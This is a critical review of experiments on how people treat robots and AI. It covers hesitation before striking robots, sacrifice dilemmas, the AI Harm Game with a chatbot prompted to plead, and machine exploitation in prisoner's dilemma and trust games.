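Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, did manage to time people. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 101 participants watched a Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that resembles an insect. The experimenter then fixed it to a board with a magnet, handed the participant a mallet and told them to strike it. Some participants had first read a story about "Frank", who was friendly, liked to play and whose favorite color was red. Others had read about a nameless "object" that had got out of the building the week before and had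 behaved oddly ever since, and the rest had read no story.

People took 5.4 seconds on average to strike Frank and 6.1 seconds to strike the robot in the other story, compared with 3.5 seconds when there was no story. Both differences from the no-story condition only just reached statistical significance, in one-tailed tests, which are more lenient because they count an effect in only one direction. A name and a personality delayed people no more than a short history of odd behavior did. Whether the robot had been moving made no overall difference, but the stories had a clear effect only for robots that had been lying still (6.5 seconds with a story, 2.6 without).

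A long pause could have many causes, so Darling and colleagues also gave participants a standard empathy questionnaire. One part measures empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others. People who scored above the median on that part took 6.4 seconds to strike, and the rest took 3.6. This result was stronger than the effect of the stories. The researchers argue that if people had paused only because they were puzzled or worried about breaking something valuable, compassionate people would have had no special reason to pause longer.

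That argument makes empathy for the robot more likely but doesn't establish it. The questionnaire measures concern for others in general, and a compassionate person may also worry more about breaking something that belongs to the people in the lab. The stories could add to that worry, because both say the toy had been in the lab for months.

The better evidence is that empathic concern and hesitation were correlated when the robot had a story (0.37) but not when it didn't (−0.12). However, the researchers calculated these figures only for the robots that had been lying still, after noticing that the stories had the largest effect there. Darling told Lalji (2015), in *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, that naming the robot Frank and giving it a backstory had "a huge effect on the high-empathy people". The study supports a more modest claim about the two stories together,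 rather than about Frank's in particular.

### Interviews about a mallet

Darling and colleagues asked participants why they had hesitated, and many mentioned sympathy, but the researchers didn't publish a count of the reasons. Riddoch and Cross (2021) focused on such reasons in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*. They analyzed interviews with 65 people in Glasgow, aged 18 to 83, who had each just been told to hit a robot called Pepper.

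Pepper is a humanoid robot, 120 centimeters tall, with big eyes and a childlike voice. Participants had spent about ten minutes with it. They drew it and made notes on its appearance, watched it pretend to vacuum and play the saxophone, and then helped it with a shopping list by answering questions such as whether they preferred tea or coffee.

After a separate computer task, the experimenter had participants sit in front of Pepper again and put on safety goggles. The experimenter claimed that the lab studied what happens when somebody has to disable a malfunctioning robot, so this Pepper was one of ten that would break safely and were easy to repair. The experimenter then handed them a metal mallet and asked for "one hard hit on the head".

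Riddoch and Cross instructed participants to hit a Pepper robot and measured their hesitation from the end of the instruction until they began to stand up. The experimenter then stopped them, so nobody hit Pepper, which would have been too expensive. Anyone who protested was told "It's just part of the experiment", and three protests counted as a refusal.

Only three people refused. Of the 62 who agreed, 37 said they hadn't wanted to hit Pepper but believed the experiment required it. Some didn't want to spoil the research, and one didn't want to be rude. Another said they would have refused if the experimenter had asked them to hit a personal robot at home, because "There's no reason for it." Seven people said they had no problem with the instruction.

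Most of this reluctance would have been hard for an observer to see. Riddoch and Cross report that 44 people stood up without protest. If they were among the same 65 people, at least 19 of the 44 had not wanted to hit Pepper.

A person can also not want to hit Pepper without caring about it. In the interviews, people described many different thoughts they'd had, and most mentioned several.

| What people mentioned | Number of people (of 65) |
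|---|---|
| Taking in the instruction and working out what to do | 30 |
| Dislike of destroying property | 30 |
| The cost of the robot | 25 |
| The waste | 19 |
| Surprise at the mallet, or at its weight | 18 |
| A feeling of connection with Pepper | 16 |
| Fear that Pepper would react | 13 |
| How to do the most damage | 7 |
| Suspicion that the instruction was a joke | 6 |

Concern for Pepper itself is a fairly small part of this. Of the 16 people who felt a connection, 10 spoke of things like friendship, affection or a bond, and some of the others compared the feeling to what they felt for their car. Participants who feared that Pepper would react were sometimes afraid for themselves, and one thought the robot might hit back. Another hoped that it was switched off because "he can probably feel pain". Nine people compared the situation to hitting someone weaker, such as a child or a puppy,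 and five objected that the robot had done nothing to deserve it.

Hesitation time can therefore overstate or understate people's reluctance. Seven people used the pause to plan how to do the most damage, one of them because the claim that Pepper was shatterproof sounded like a challenge. A researcher who measured only the length of the pause would have counted their planning as reluctance. Four others said it happened so quickly that they followed the instruction without thinking, so their short pauses don't show that they didn't care.

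In the interviews, 24 people also described feelings that conflicted with their beliefs. They knew that Pepper was just a machine but felt upset, stressed or anxious, or felt that hitting it would be wrong. One wondered why hitting Pepper had seemed so much harder than smashing a computer. Altogether, 33 people spoke of Pepper as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. This total doesn't show how many thought Pepper could suffer, because someone who only saw it as female would also be counted.

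Thirty-one people were relieved when the experimenter stopped them, and one had been "ready to cry". Five had been excited about smashing something and felt cheated.

People's answers may be unreliable. They had just agreed to attack a robot with a mallet and then learned that it was a trick, so they had a motive to insist that they had never wanted to. One researcher categorized nearly all the answers, because a second coder handled only six transcripts before falling ill. An introductory video had also mentioned that Pepper was "4 years old", which may have encouraged people to compare it to a child. Standing up also doesn't prove that someone would have struck Pepper. Twenty people spoke of giving it only a light tap, and some might have balked once they were standing over it.

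The larger gap is that Riddoch and Cross didn't compare people's reasons for pausing with how long they took to stand up. Their interviews show that people can pause for many reasons besides sympathy. But without that comparison, they can't say how much time each reason added, or whether people who felt a connection with Pepper took longer than those who were thinking about the cost.

*Investigating the effect of cardio visual synchrony* (2023), a companion paper on the same experiment, describes an attempt to make people like Pepper more by flashing its lights in time with the participant's heartbeat. The flashing didn't make people like Pepper more, and it made no difference to hesitation. The researchers question whether hesitation is a suitable measure of attachment. The interviews are better grounds for that doubt than the flashing lights, because an experiment that didn't change liking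 can't show whether hesitation would have changed with it.

The Glasgow interviews also weaken the MIT result somewhat, because some of the extra hesitation may have been time spent taking in the instruction. People who had just read about a robot's favorite color had more to make sense of when told to strike it than people who had read nothing. Surprise at the mallet can't explain why the MIT groups differed, because people were assigned to them at random and surprise should have been about equally common in each. The time needed to take in the instruction doesn't explain why people with more empathic concern paused longer, so some of the extra time may still have been sympathy.

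### How much obedience reveals

In Glasgow, at least 37 people agreed to hit Pepper even though they did not want to. If the three who refused didn't want to either, then 37 of 40 unwilling people (93%) agreed, compared with all seven who had no problem with the instruction. These rates are so close that we can infer almost nothing about whether a person was willing from the fact that they agreed. The same is probably true in Eindhoven, where everyone gave the maximum shock, though no one interviewed those participants. The fact that people harm a robot when instructed to is therefore poor evidence that they don't care what happens to it.

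It is less certain how much of the harm the instruction caused, because none of these experiments gave some participants an order and others a free choice while keeping the robot and the act the same. Far more people refused in Duisburg, where switching off Nao was optional, but switching off a robot is also much milder than hitting one with a mallet. The best evidence that authority mattered is that many people in Glasgow gave it as their reason, but people aren't always right about why they did something.

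Their comments suggest that they often had reasons for complying, rather than obeying blindly. Several assumed that the experiment must have a good purpose, and two thought that testing the robot would make it safer for people's homes. This fits the theory that Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues call "engaged followership", in which people go along with an authority because they identify with its goals. Others seem to have reasoned about ownership. One concluded, "it's your experiment, it's your robot, sure." An owner's permission normally makes it acceptable to break a toaster, but it wouldn't be enough to justify harming a robot that was a moral patient. People who relied on that permission were apparently treating Pepper as property, even if they disliked the task.

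Concern may be easier to detect in how people obey than in whether they do. Students in the virtual experiment stressed the right answer, and people in Glasgow planned to tap Pepper lightly although the experimenter had asked for a hard hit. Recording only the final voltage, or who stood up, would miss both behaviours. Even a light tap is ambiguous, because people might be trying to avoid hurting a friend or damaging an expensive machine. Riddoch and Cross recommend asking people open questions as well as measuring what they do. Interviews have weaknesses, but theirs could distinguish someone who was bracing to hit a friend from someone who was working out where Pepper would break.

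## Choosing whether to sacrifice a robot to save people

In the experiments with mallets and electric shocks, people's only reason to harm the robot was that an experimenter wanted them to. Sacrifice dilemmas give them a much better reason, because harming the robot saves people. Someone who still refuses would seem to care about the robot a great deal. But in nearly all of these studies, both the robot and the people are imaginary, so the answers count as stated concern.

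### A robot against a group of injured people

These dilemmas are variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people say they would pull a lever to send it down another track, where it would kill one person. Far fewer say they would push a large person into its path to stop it, although the number of deaths would be the same.

In *Saving the Robot or the Human?* (2019), Sari Nijssen, Barbara Müller, Rick van Baaren and Markus Paulus gave participants scenarios in which they could save a group of people from death or serious injury by sacrificing an individual who was otherwise safe. The individual was a human, a humanlike robot or a machinelike robot. In Radboud University's *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), Nijssen explains that soldiers sometimes mourn mine-clearing robots and hold funerals for them, and that the team wanted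 to know how far such empathy goes.

In the first experiment, participants also read either a neutral story about the robot or one that gave it human attributes. *Caring About Robots* (2019), a blog post about the research, reports that participants were more likely to sacrifice robots than humans, though some refused to sacrifice a robot. They were less likely to sacrifice a robot if it looked human or the story gave it human attributes.

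In the second experiment, one story showed the robot acting on its own initiative (agency), and another gave it feelings. Feelings reduced people's willingness to sacrifice the robot more than agency did. Ladak and colleagues found the same pattern in people's ratings of AIs.

The size of these effects is less clear than their direction. LMU Munich's *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019) reports that "many" participants who had read about the robot's feelings were ready to sacrifice the injured people instead. It gives no figure, so "many" could mean a tenth of them or most of them. The headline also makes the choice sound more common than the blog post does.

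Paulus told LMU Munich that the participants had "attributed a certain moral status to the robot". They might instead have favored a character they knew something about over anonymous strangers. Familiarity alone doesn't explain why feelings mattered more than agency, though, because both stories made the robot a character.

A bigger limitation is that the stories told participants what the robot was like. Someone who reads that a robot feels pain may accept this for the sake of the exercise, as people accept that the trolley has no brakes. Like survey answers about "sentient AI", their answer then describes only what they think they would owe a robot that feels.

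Appearance seems to matter even without such a story. *The effect of conversation on altruism* summarizes an experiment by Laurel Riek and colleagues in which participants watched film clips about a boy or one of four robots, ranging from a Roomba to a humanlike android. The researchers then asked participants which of the four robots they would save in an earthquake. Participants felt more empathy for the humanlike robots and said they would take greater risks to save them.

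### Four robots and a shielded room

People may also spare a robot because it is useful. *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function* (Wang and Krumhuber, 2018) separated usefulness from feelings better than most studies. It first showed that a robot's job affects how much feeling people think it has. Among 151 people in London, robots with social jobs, such as keeping lonely people company, scored 26 out of 100 for emotion, and robots with economic jobs, such as selling things in stores, scored 14. The job did not affect how well people thought the robots could reason.

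In a later study, 110 people imagined that an electromagnetic wave was about to hit a lab containing four robots, and that a shielded room had space for only three. One robot had high social value, meaning experts expected it to provide support and companionship, and another had low social value. One of the other two had high economic value, meaning it was expected to bring in high profits, and the last had low economic value. Participants rated how willing they were to sacrifice each robot to save the other three, and how much pain and sadness it would feel if the wave hit it.

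| Description of the robot | Pain and sadness (0 to 7) | Willingness to sacrifice it (0 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| High social value | 3.62 | 2.95 |
| High economic value | 2.29 | 3.60 |
| Low social value | 2.43 | 5.56 |
| Low economic value | 2.35 | 5.45 |

The more pain and sadness participants attributed to a robot, the less willing they were to sacrifice it (a correlation of −0.33). Part of this correlation comes from the descriptions, since participants attributed the most feeling to the companion robot and were least willing to sacrifice it. But people who thought a given robot would suffer more were also somewhat less willing to sacrifice that robot (a correlation of about −0.28, based on a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads).

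Wang and Krumhuber conclude that high social value gives a robot rights as a moral patient. The table supports a simpler explanation for most of the differences, which is that participants protected robots that were valuable to someone. They thought the profitable robot would suffer no more than the unprofitable one, yet they were almost two points less willing to sacrifice it. They were only 0.65 points less willing to sacrifice the companion robot than the profitable one, and even that robot may have been protected partly because lonely people would miss it.

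The correlation also doesn't show which came first. People may spare a robot because they think it would suffer, or decide that it wouldn't suffer because they are willing to sacrifice it. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, found evidence for the second. They asked people about imaginary robots indistinguishable from humans. When the robots were presented as workers in hazardous environments, people were less inclined to think they could understand being harmed, and expressed less moral concern for them.

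De Freitas and colleagues compare this to the way meat eaters play down the minds of the animals they eat. They cite an experiment in which people thought kangaroos were less capable of suffering when the animals were labeled "food animals". If the comparison is right, people may find it easiest to deny the feelings of the robots they most often send into danger.

### Saving a robot and breaking the law

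Nijssen's results worried the legal scholar Kamil Mamak, because someone who lets people die to spare a robot may be committing a crime. *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* (Mamak, 2021) gives the example of Polish law, under which anyone who fails to help a person in immediate danger of death or grievous injury can be imprisoned for up to three years. The law excuses people who could not have helped without putting themselves or another person in such danger, but not people who were only protecting a robot. If someone is on fire and your expensive coat is the only thing that could put out the flames, you have to use the coat, and Mamak thinks you would likewise have to sacrifice a robot to save someone.

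Mamak also cites the European Convention on Human Rights, which permits killing in only a few situations, such as defending a person from unlawful violence, but not to save a robot.

The ethical ranking is less settled. If moral status depends on properties like sentience and intelligence, Mamak writes, a robot with the mind of an insect ranks below a human, but a robot much like us might be our equal, and one that surpassed us might even take priority. On Kant's view of animals, which some philosophers extend to robots, we should treat them kindly only because cruelty to them would harden us toward people. That puts humans first in every case. The stories in Nijssen's study fall in the disputed territory, since they described robots with feelings. (Even a robot that was fully our equal would still be one individual against a group.)

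People who refuse to sacrifice a robot may still value humans more. Someone who won't push a stranger in front of a trolley to save five people usually objects to doing the killing themselves, rather than believing that one life is worth more than five. People may feel some of the same reluctance about destroying a robot that was in no danger. Nijssen's participants also sacrificed robots more readily than humans, which is hard to reconcile with valuing robots above people. They spared humanlike robots more often than machinelike ones, but this shows a preference for one kind of robot over another. To find out whether anyone prefers a robot to a human, researchers would have to put one of each in equal danger and let participants rescue only one.

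This answers the criticism about people's values better than the criticism about the law. Under the Polish rule, a person who knowingly failed to help could not use the belief that humans are more important than robots as a defense. But Mamak goes too far in writing that anyone who hesitated to sacrifice the robot would be committing a crime, since a person who hesitates briefly and then saves everyone has helped. The duty to rescue also varies by country, and in England and most US states, a stranger generally has no such duty.

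Mamak is also concerned about people who mistake a robot for a human. They would lack criminal intent, but the real human could still die. Mamak therefore recommends that humanlike robots carry something visible from a distance, such as a light on the head, and that they signal to self-driving cars that they are not human. These measures would prevent mistakes but wouldn't change the minds of people like Nijssen's participants, who sometimes spared an individual they knew was a robot.

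### How imagined choices compare with real ones

All this matters for the law only if people would do what they say. Research with human and animal victims suggests that they often wouldn't.

In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each and told them that another participant was about to receive a series of electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, they could pay up to £1 to weaken or cancel the shock before watching the other person's hand on video. A random multiplier could turn whatever they kept into as much as £200. The other participant was an accomplice, and the videos were recordings. Another 26 people read a description of the situation and said what they would do.

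People who only imagined the choice said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep any money. Those who faced it kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept some. FeldmanHall and colleagues had also asked 88 other people to predict the result, and 74% expected participants to be kinder when the shocks were real.

Some of the difference may come from how the two groups were asked. The readers said whether they would give up the money or keep it, while the people with real money made 20 small decisions on a sliding scale, which made it easy to keep a little each time. Those with real money still spent about £7.50 on average to protect a stranger.

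A gap this large still casts doubt on the moral answers people give when they have nothing at stake. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people's imagined choices were closer to real behavior when they were given more detail about the situation. The short written scenarios usually used in research on robots may therefore be especially unreliable.

But FeldmanHall's participants profited from the harm, unlike someone who sacrifices a robot to save injured people. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested a more similar choice in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. At Ghent University, 192 students each saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. In 20 seconds, the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The experimenter said that the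 study was not about obedience and that students should do whatever they thought best. The students learned only afterwards that no mouse was shocked.

Another 83 students read about the same situation and said whether they would press the button. Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) report in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* that 84% of those with real mice pressed it, while 66% of those with imaginary mice said they would. With samples of this size, the true difference could be between about 7 and 29 percentage points. Bostyn and colleagues mention research in which people were more willing to sacrifice one to save several in virtual reality than on paper. If robots are similar, people would sacrifice them more often in real life than Nijssen's participants said they would.

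One to two weeks before the session with the mice, the students had rated ten imaginary trolley-style dilemmas. Their ratings didn't predict who pressed the button, though they were related to how the students felt and thought about the real decision.

Critics objected to drawing large conclusions from the study by Bostyn and colleagues. Bialek (2019) disputes the idea that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real decisions. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point out that earlier studies had already compared hypothetical and real decisions, and that Bostyn and colleagues had changed the victims to mice and the harm to electric shock. The complaint about these changes is fair, because a person's view about killing people may have little to do with whether they would shock mice.

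In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) answer that their study was large enough to find a connection. Among the students who only imagined the mice, the ratings correlated at about 0.21 with what they said they would do. The experiment with real mice had a 97% chance of detecting a correlation that strong. Both groups were deciding about mice, so the change of victim can't be the whole explanation. However, the 0.21 comes from only 83 students, and the true figure may well be lower, which would make it harder to detect.

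Neither side has the most useful comparison, because no student answered the question about imaginary mice and then faced the real ones. A question about the same choice might have predicted what the students did much better than ten stories about trolleys did. A person's answer to Nijssen's dilemma might likewise predict fairly well what they would do in that exact situation.

Some comparisons between victims may be more reliable than the overall rate of sacrifice. Caviola and colleagues ran ten studies of imagined and real-life dilemmas with 4,662 participants. People found it more acceptable to harm a few animals to save more animals than to harm a few humans to save more humans. Their reluctance was strongest for humans, followed by dogs, chimpanzees, pigs and inanimate objects. A machinelike robot would probably rank near the objects and a robot with feelings higher, which seems to be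 how Nijssen's participants ranked them. So even if people sacrificed every kind of robot more often in real life than in imagined dilemmas, they might still be more reluctant to sacrifice some kinds than others.

A difference in people's judgments about an imagined situation can also reverse when the situation is real. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* describes an experiment with a small game show, in which people judged whether somebody should press a button. Their judgments depended on whether that person was a player or a member of the audience. When the researchers staged the game show, this difference was the opposite of what it had been when people only imagined it, and matched the one in people's answers about a far-fetched train scenario. The researchers suggest that people judging an imagined situation are calmer than those who are in it, and don't realize how much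 that affects their answers.

### Noise blasts for robots and people

None of these experiments made anyone choose between a robot and people in danger, even in virtual reality. *Our Robots, Our Team* (Fraune, 2020) comes closest, though the harm was only loud noise. At New Mexico State University, 81 students joined teams of two humans and two robots and competed at guessing prices. After each round, one member of the winning team assigned a blast of noise to each of the eight players. In the main rounds, the levels ranged from 80 decibels to 135, which is well above the threshold of pain. Each level could go to only one player, so giving a robot a quieter blast left the louder ones for the others.

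Each student played alone against a computer program but believed that there were other players who would hear the noise. The students made their choices in private, and none of them heard anything above 100 decibels.

On average, participants gave quieter blasts to robots on their own team than to humans on the other team, even when the robots were beeping discs that looked like robot vacuum cleaners. These participants put robots ahead of humans, which Nijssen's dilemma can't show. But they gave humans quieter blasts than robots overall, and whether the target was a teammate made much more difference than whether it was human. They seem to have acted more from loyalty to their team than from a belief that robots matter more than people.

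The experimenter had told participants that the noise was about as unpleasant for robots as for humans, and their ratings of the robots' and humans' pain did not reliably differ. If they believed the experimenter, they were choosing which players would feel pain, and it's less surprising that they spared their teammates. But when Fraune asked about the capacity for feelings in general, the same participants rated the robots far below the humans. Some may have repeated what the experimenter had said about the noise without quite believing it.

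Feelings also mattered less here than in Nijssen's dilemma. Participants gave quieter blasts to robot teammates they considered useful (a correlation of −0.33), part of the group (−0.26) or capable of thought and planning (−0.25), but Fraune reports no such link for the capacity to feel. The correlations are modest, the sample was small, and Fraune didn't vary the robots' feelings as Nijssen did, so these findings don't overturn Nijssen's. They do fit the shielded-room study, in which much of a robot's protection came from its value to people.

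Soldiers who work with bomb-disposal robots face a more serious version of the dilemma, because the robot goes into danger in a person's place. Fraune cites research in which squads that had bonded with their robots hesitated to send them into dangerous areas. Fraune doesn't say whether any squad sent a person instead, which would be the equivalent of sparing the robot in Nijssen's dilemma.

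## Harming or exploiting an AI for money

When people can earn a few cents by making a chatbot beg for mercy, they turn the money down about half the time. But in games where a machine partner is ready to cooperate, people take advantage of it more readily than of a human. Participants in these experiments aren't following orders or trying to save a life, so their choices show what people will do to a machine for their own benefit.

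### The AI Harm Game

Carter Allen, Joshua Lewis and Lucius Caviola designed the AI Harm Game to measure moral concern for AI through behavior. Caviola described it on PRISM's podcast *A Future with Digital Minds*. Participants first chat with a version of ChatGPT that the researchers have set up to claim that it is conscious and can suffer. They then play three rounds, pressing one of two buttons in each. "Harm" earns them an extra five cents, and the AI responds with something like "please stop, don't torture me". "Not Harm" earns them nothing extra, and the AI thanks them.

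The researchers tell participants that an AI they harm will receive negative feedback and simulate suffering. They add that, according to experts, nobody can rule out that it might actually suffer. (They also secretly instructed the model not to experience any real suffering, a precaution that is hard to check.)

In an earlier version of the study, *Reluctance to Harm AI*, 394 people from Prolific harmed ChatGPT-4 in an average of 1.8 of the three rounds. In the later version, *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 US participants harmed GPT-4o in an average of 1.4 rounds. Both the model and the sample had changed, so the lower figure doesn't show that people had become kinder to AI.

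An average of 1.4 means that participants gave up about 8 of the 15 cents they could have earned. More than half of them must have spared the AI at least once, since nobody could spare it more than three times. But the average could be the same whether about half of the participants harmed the AI every time and the rest never did, or nearly everyone harmed it once or twice.

Participants rated the AI's capacity to suffer before and after the game. Most chose zero or a number very close to it both times, and the average rose only slightly. Most participants also spared the AI at least once, so some must have spared it while doubting that it could suffer. The averages don't show how many did, because the few who credited the AI with some feeling may also have been the ones who spared it most.

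When asked to explain their choices, participants usually said something like "I don't think it can really experience suffering," but added that harming the AI was still wrong. Some did not want to be the type of person who would harm it. Caviola concludes that people seemed to follow ideas about duty or good character as well as considering whether the AI would suffer.

Someone who doubted that the AI could suffer could also have spared it because of the small chance that it does. Suppose you would pay $5 to save a person from a moment of torment, and you think there is a 1% chance that the AI feels the same torment. It would then make sense to give up five cents to spare the AI. You could therefore rate its capacity to suffer near zero and still be consistent in turning down the bonus. When the researchers repeated the study with more money, participants harmed the AI more often, as this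 reasoning predicts. But people who spare an AI out of duty might also harm it for enough money, so that result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Calum Chace, one of the podcast's hosts, suggested that people may have changed their minds about the AI's consciousness when they had to decide whether to harm it. The ratings hardly changed, so they give little support to this idea.

Participants harmed the AI less in later rounds. Its pleas may have affected them, or they may have pressed "Harm" once to see what would happen and then lost interest. Women and older people were more reluctant to harm it. People were more willing to harm it if they scored higher on measures of selfishness and psychopathy, a trait marked by callousness and a lack of remorse.

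The link with psychopathy suggests that behavior in the game partly reflects how people treat each other. Similarly, compassionate people at MIT waited longer before striking a toy robot. But selfish people would want the five cents more in any game, and callous people would probably be less bothered by the AI's pleas. Both patterns could appear even if nobody cared about the AI.

### Paying to avoid unpleasant reading

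People who press the "Harm" button get five cents and a description of agony to read, while those who press the other button get a thank-you. Someone might turn down the money just to avoid reading the description, without any concern for the AI.

Caviola's team tested this by telling a separate group that they were not interacting with a live AI and that the replies were pre-written. Everything else stayed the same, so pressing "Harm" still led to the disturbing text but no longer affected what an AI produced. Caviola compares this to a children's adventure book in which the reader chooses which page to turn to. Few people would refuse to open a page because something nasty happens on it.

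Caviola says people in this group were "completely willing to harm". He gives no figure, but if that is even roughly right, the unpleasant words can't explain much of the reluctance in the main study. A demand effect is also less likely, because both groups saw the same "Harm" label and so got the same hint about what a decent person would do.

The words may still have been harder to read when they seemed to come from someone, just as an insult from a stranger on the street hurts more than the same insult in a novel. Participants who played with the live AI were more likely to feel they had interacted with "someone", even though most didn't think it could suffer. They may therefore have been sparing themselves discomfort rather than protecting the AI.

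Researchers could separate these motives by hiding the AI's reply. A person who wants to protect the AI would have just as much reason to spare it, but a person who only wants to avoid reading its pleas could take the money. Researchers could also test a live AI that receives the same negative feedback but doesn't plead. If people harmed it almost every time, the pleading would account for most of the reluctance to harm the AI that does. In a third version, a live AI could respond to the button with a harrowing account of a car accident. Participants would still get an unpleasant reply to their choice, but the AI would not be presenting itself as a victim.

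The game also lacks a comparison with human victims. Harming an AI about half the time is less than we might expect from people who believe it feels nothing, but it might be more than they would harm a person for five cents. We can't assume they would always refuse to harm a person, since everyone in the FeldmanHall experiment kept some money even though it meant a stranger received shocks.

### Playing a prisoner's dilemma with an AI

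In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, and had each of them play a cooperation game once with either an anonymous human or an AI. One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Converted into dollars, the payoffs were as follows.

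| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get $1.40, partner gets $1.40 | You get $0, partner gets $2.00 |
| You defect | You get $2.00, partner gets $0 | You get $0.60, partner gets $0.60 |

Whatever your partner does, you earn 60 cents more by defecting. But if you both defect, you each get 60 cents, when you could each have had $1.40 by cooperating. Defecting against a partner who cooperates gains you 60 cents but costs your partner $1.40.

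Of the people who played with a human, 49% cooperated, compared with 36% of those who played with an AI. People often cooperate less with a partner identified as a machine, which researchers call the machine penalty. The difference here was significant in a one-tailed test but would narrowly miss significance in the more usual two-tailed test.

In a study by Karpus and colleagues, people seem to have been more willing to take advantage of a partner they trusted when that partner was an AI. The researchers asked participants in a prisoner's dilemma what they thought their partner would do, because people might cooperate less with an AI to protect themselves if they expect it to defect. 59% expected a human to cooperate and 52% expected an AI to, which was not a reliable difference. Among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a human and only 54% with an AI.

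The Trust game gives much stronger evidence of this. The first player can end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Second players don't need to guess whether their partner will cooperate, because the first player already has. 75% of second players shared the points when the first player was human and 34% when it was an AI, a difference far too large to be due to chance. People playing first were about as likely to trust an AI (78%) as a human (74%).

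In the Trust game, however, a first player may hand over the decision in the hope of earning more. To test how people respond to pure kindness, Karpus and colleagues designed a longer game in which the partner took a risk that could only benefit the participant, who could then share the winnings or keep everything. Participants shared with 43% of kind humans and 22% of kind AIs.

People seemed to take advantage of the AI mostly when doing so earned them more money, not just to beat it. In another game, the Stag Hunt, a player who defected against a cooperative partner earned more than that partner, but less than they would have earned by cooperating. Cooperation rates with humans (86%) and AIs (80%) did not differ reliably in this game. Even people who cooperated with an AI were more likely to give selfish reasons, while those who cooperated with a human more often mentioned their mutual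 interest.

### Guilt about exploiting machines

Karpus and colleagues also asked participants how they felt about the outcome. Those who had kept everything after a partner's kindness felt much less guilty if the partner was an AI. *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) had already reported that people feel less guilt about making unfair offers to a machine than to a human. An earlier paper by de Melo and Gratch (2015) is titled *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines*. If so, people may mind when a machine earns more than they do but not when it earns less.

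In these games, people exploit machines more than humans and say they feel less guilty about it, so their reported guilt matches their behavior fairly well. In the AI Harm Game, by contrast, many people said that the AI felt nothing but still gave up money to spare it.

How guilty people feel about exploiting an AI also varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, a 2025 study, compared people in Japan and the United States who had exploited a cooperative AI. On a scale from 0 to 6, average guilt was 2.5 among the Japanese participants and 0.7 among the Americans. The Japanese participants also reported more anger (0.9 versus 0.1), so the difference in guilt may be partly due to a greater willingness to report negative feelings in general. Still, most research on the machine penalty has used participants from a few Western countries, and its findings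 about guilt may not hold elsewhere.

### What the machine loses

Taking all the points from a person leaves that person poorer, but it is much less obvious what an AI loses. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that AI agents don't themselves benefit from money. If nobody receives the AI's share, a player who defects against a cooperative AI earns 60 cents more than by cooperating, at no one's expense. A player could therefore care a great deal about an AI's welfare and still take its points.

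People may hesitate in the AI Harm Game but not in the Trust game because the AI supposedly suffers in the Harm Game, and suffering would matter to any being capable of it. In the Trust game, the AI only loses money it can't spend. The payoffs also differ. A second player in the Trust game gains 60 cents by exploiting the AI, which is 12 times the bonus for harming it in a round of the Harm Game.

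In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2025) varied whether a machine's earnings went to a human behind it, to the machine itself or to nobody. When the money went to the machine or to nobody, people showed little concern for the machine's earnings, and only a small fraction gave up any of their own money to benefit it. A large fraction treated the machine like a human only when a human behind it received the money. This suggests that people in cooperation games respond to whether someone loses out, and that much of what looks like exploitation is unwillingness to give up money when no person benefits.

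It probably isn't the whole explanation. In a later round of their experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI was earning money for the institution it represented. These participants still exploited it in the Trust game, even though the institution would lose real money. But an institution is a less sympathetic victim than a person, so this doesn't show that they would have done the same to an individual.

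People also give money to machines that have no use for it. In *Heuristic thinking and altruism toward machines in people impacted by COVID-19* (2021), de Melo, Gratch and Krueger gave 186 people 12 tickets for a $30 lottery and let them share the tickets with a human or a computer in a dictator game, where the recipient has no say. Based on the published regressions, participants gave about 44% of the tickets to humans and 38% to computers. Even the share given to computers was higher than the 10% to 25% that, according to the paper, people typically give each other in such games.

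The participants who reported the most distress from the pandemic gave as much to computers as to humans. The researchers think these people were relying more on intuition, which may lead people to treat machines socially. But they also gave odd wrong answers to some simple puzzles more often, and the researchers considered whether they had been distracted. Someone who clicks through a study without reading it carefully would also treat humans and computers alike.

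In *Dictator Game Decisions with Robot Recipients*, Dev and colleagues (2026) report that participants in two countries gave more to robots they found likeable, humanlike and suited to social roles. None of these qualities makes money more useful to a robot. People often refuse to waste money on a machine, but they are apparently more willing to do so when they find it likeable.

### Conversation and repeated play

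The machine penalty depends partly on what people think they are playing with. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot and were told either the truth or a lie about which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with bots. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), Jiang, Yang and colleagues had 30 people play 150 rounds with the same language model, described at different times as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. The description affected most measures of cooperation, though the sample was very small.

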